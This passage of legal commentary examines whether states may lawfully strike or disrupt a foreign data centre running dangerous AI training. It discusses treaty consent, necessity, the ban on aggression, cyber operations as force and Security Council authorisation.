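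A treaty cannot authorize strikes on every target. Countries that never joined have not consented, and the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. Signing might count as a party's consent to strikes on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether advance consent remains valid once the government objects. A state could not rely on necessity either, because necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as one.

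Defenders of Protective Actions can reply that a rule against force makes little sense if obeying it leads to extinction. Judge Shahabuddeen's argument that states have no freedom to end their own coexistence might support a finding that the training itself is unlawful. But that finding would not by itself entitle every state that believes the danger is real to bomb the data centre, and a state's intelligence could be wrong.

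It is harder to say whether a cyber operation counts as force. Many governments accept that it does if its effects resemble those of a bombing, so destroying a data centre's cooling system would probably count. Briefly interrupting a training run might fall below that level, but it would still interfere with another state's territory and so need a justification. The state responsible could justify it as a countermeasure if its rival had actually broken the treaty, but would itself be in breach if the rival had not.

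The Security Council can lawfully authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack. The United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council could act much more easily against a project in a third country than against one of theirs.
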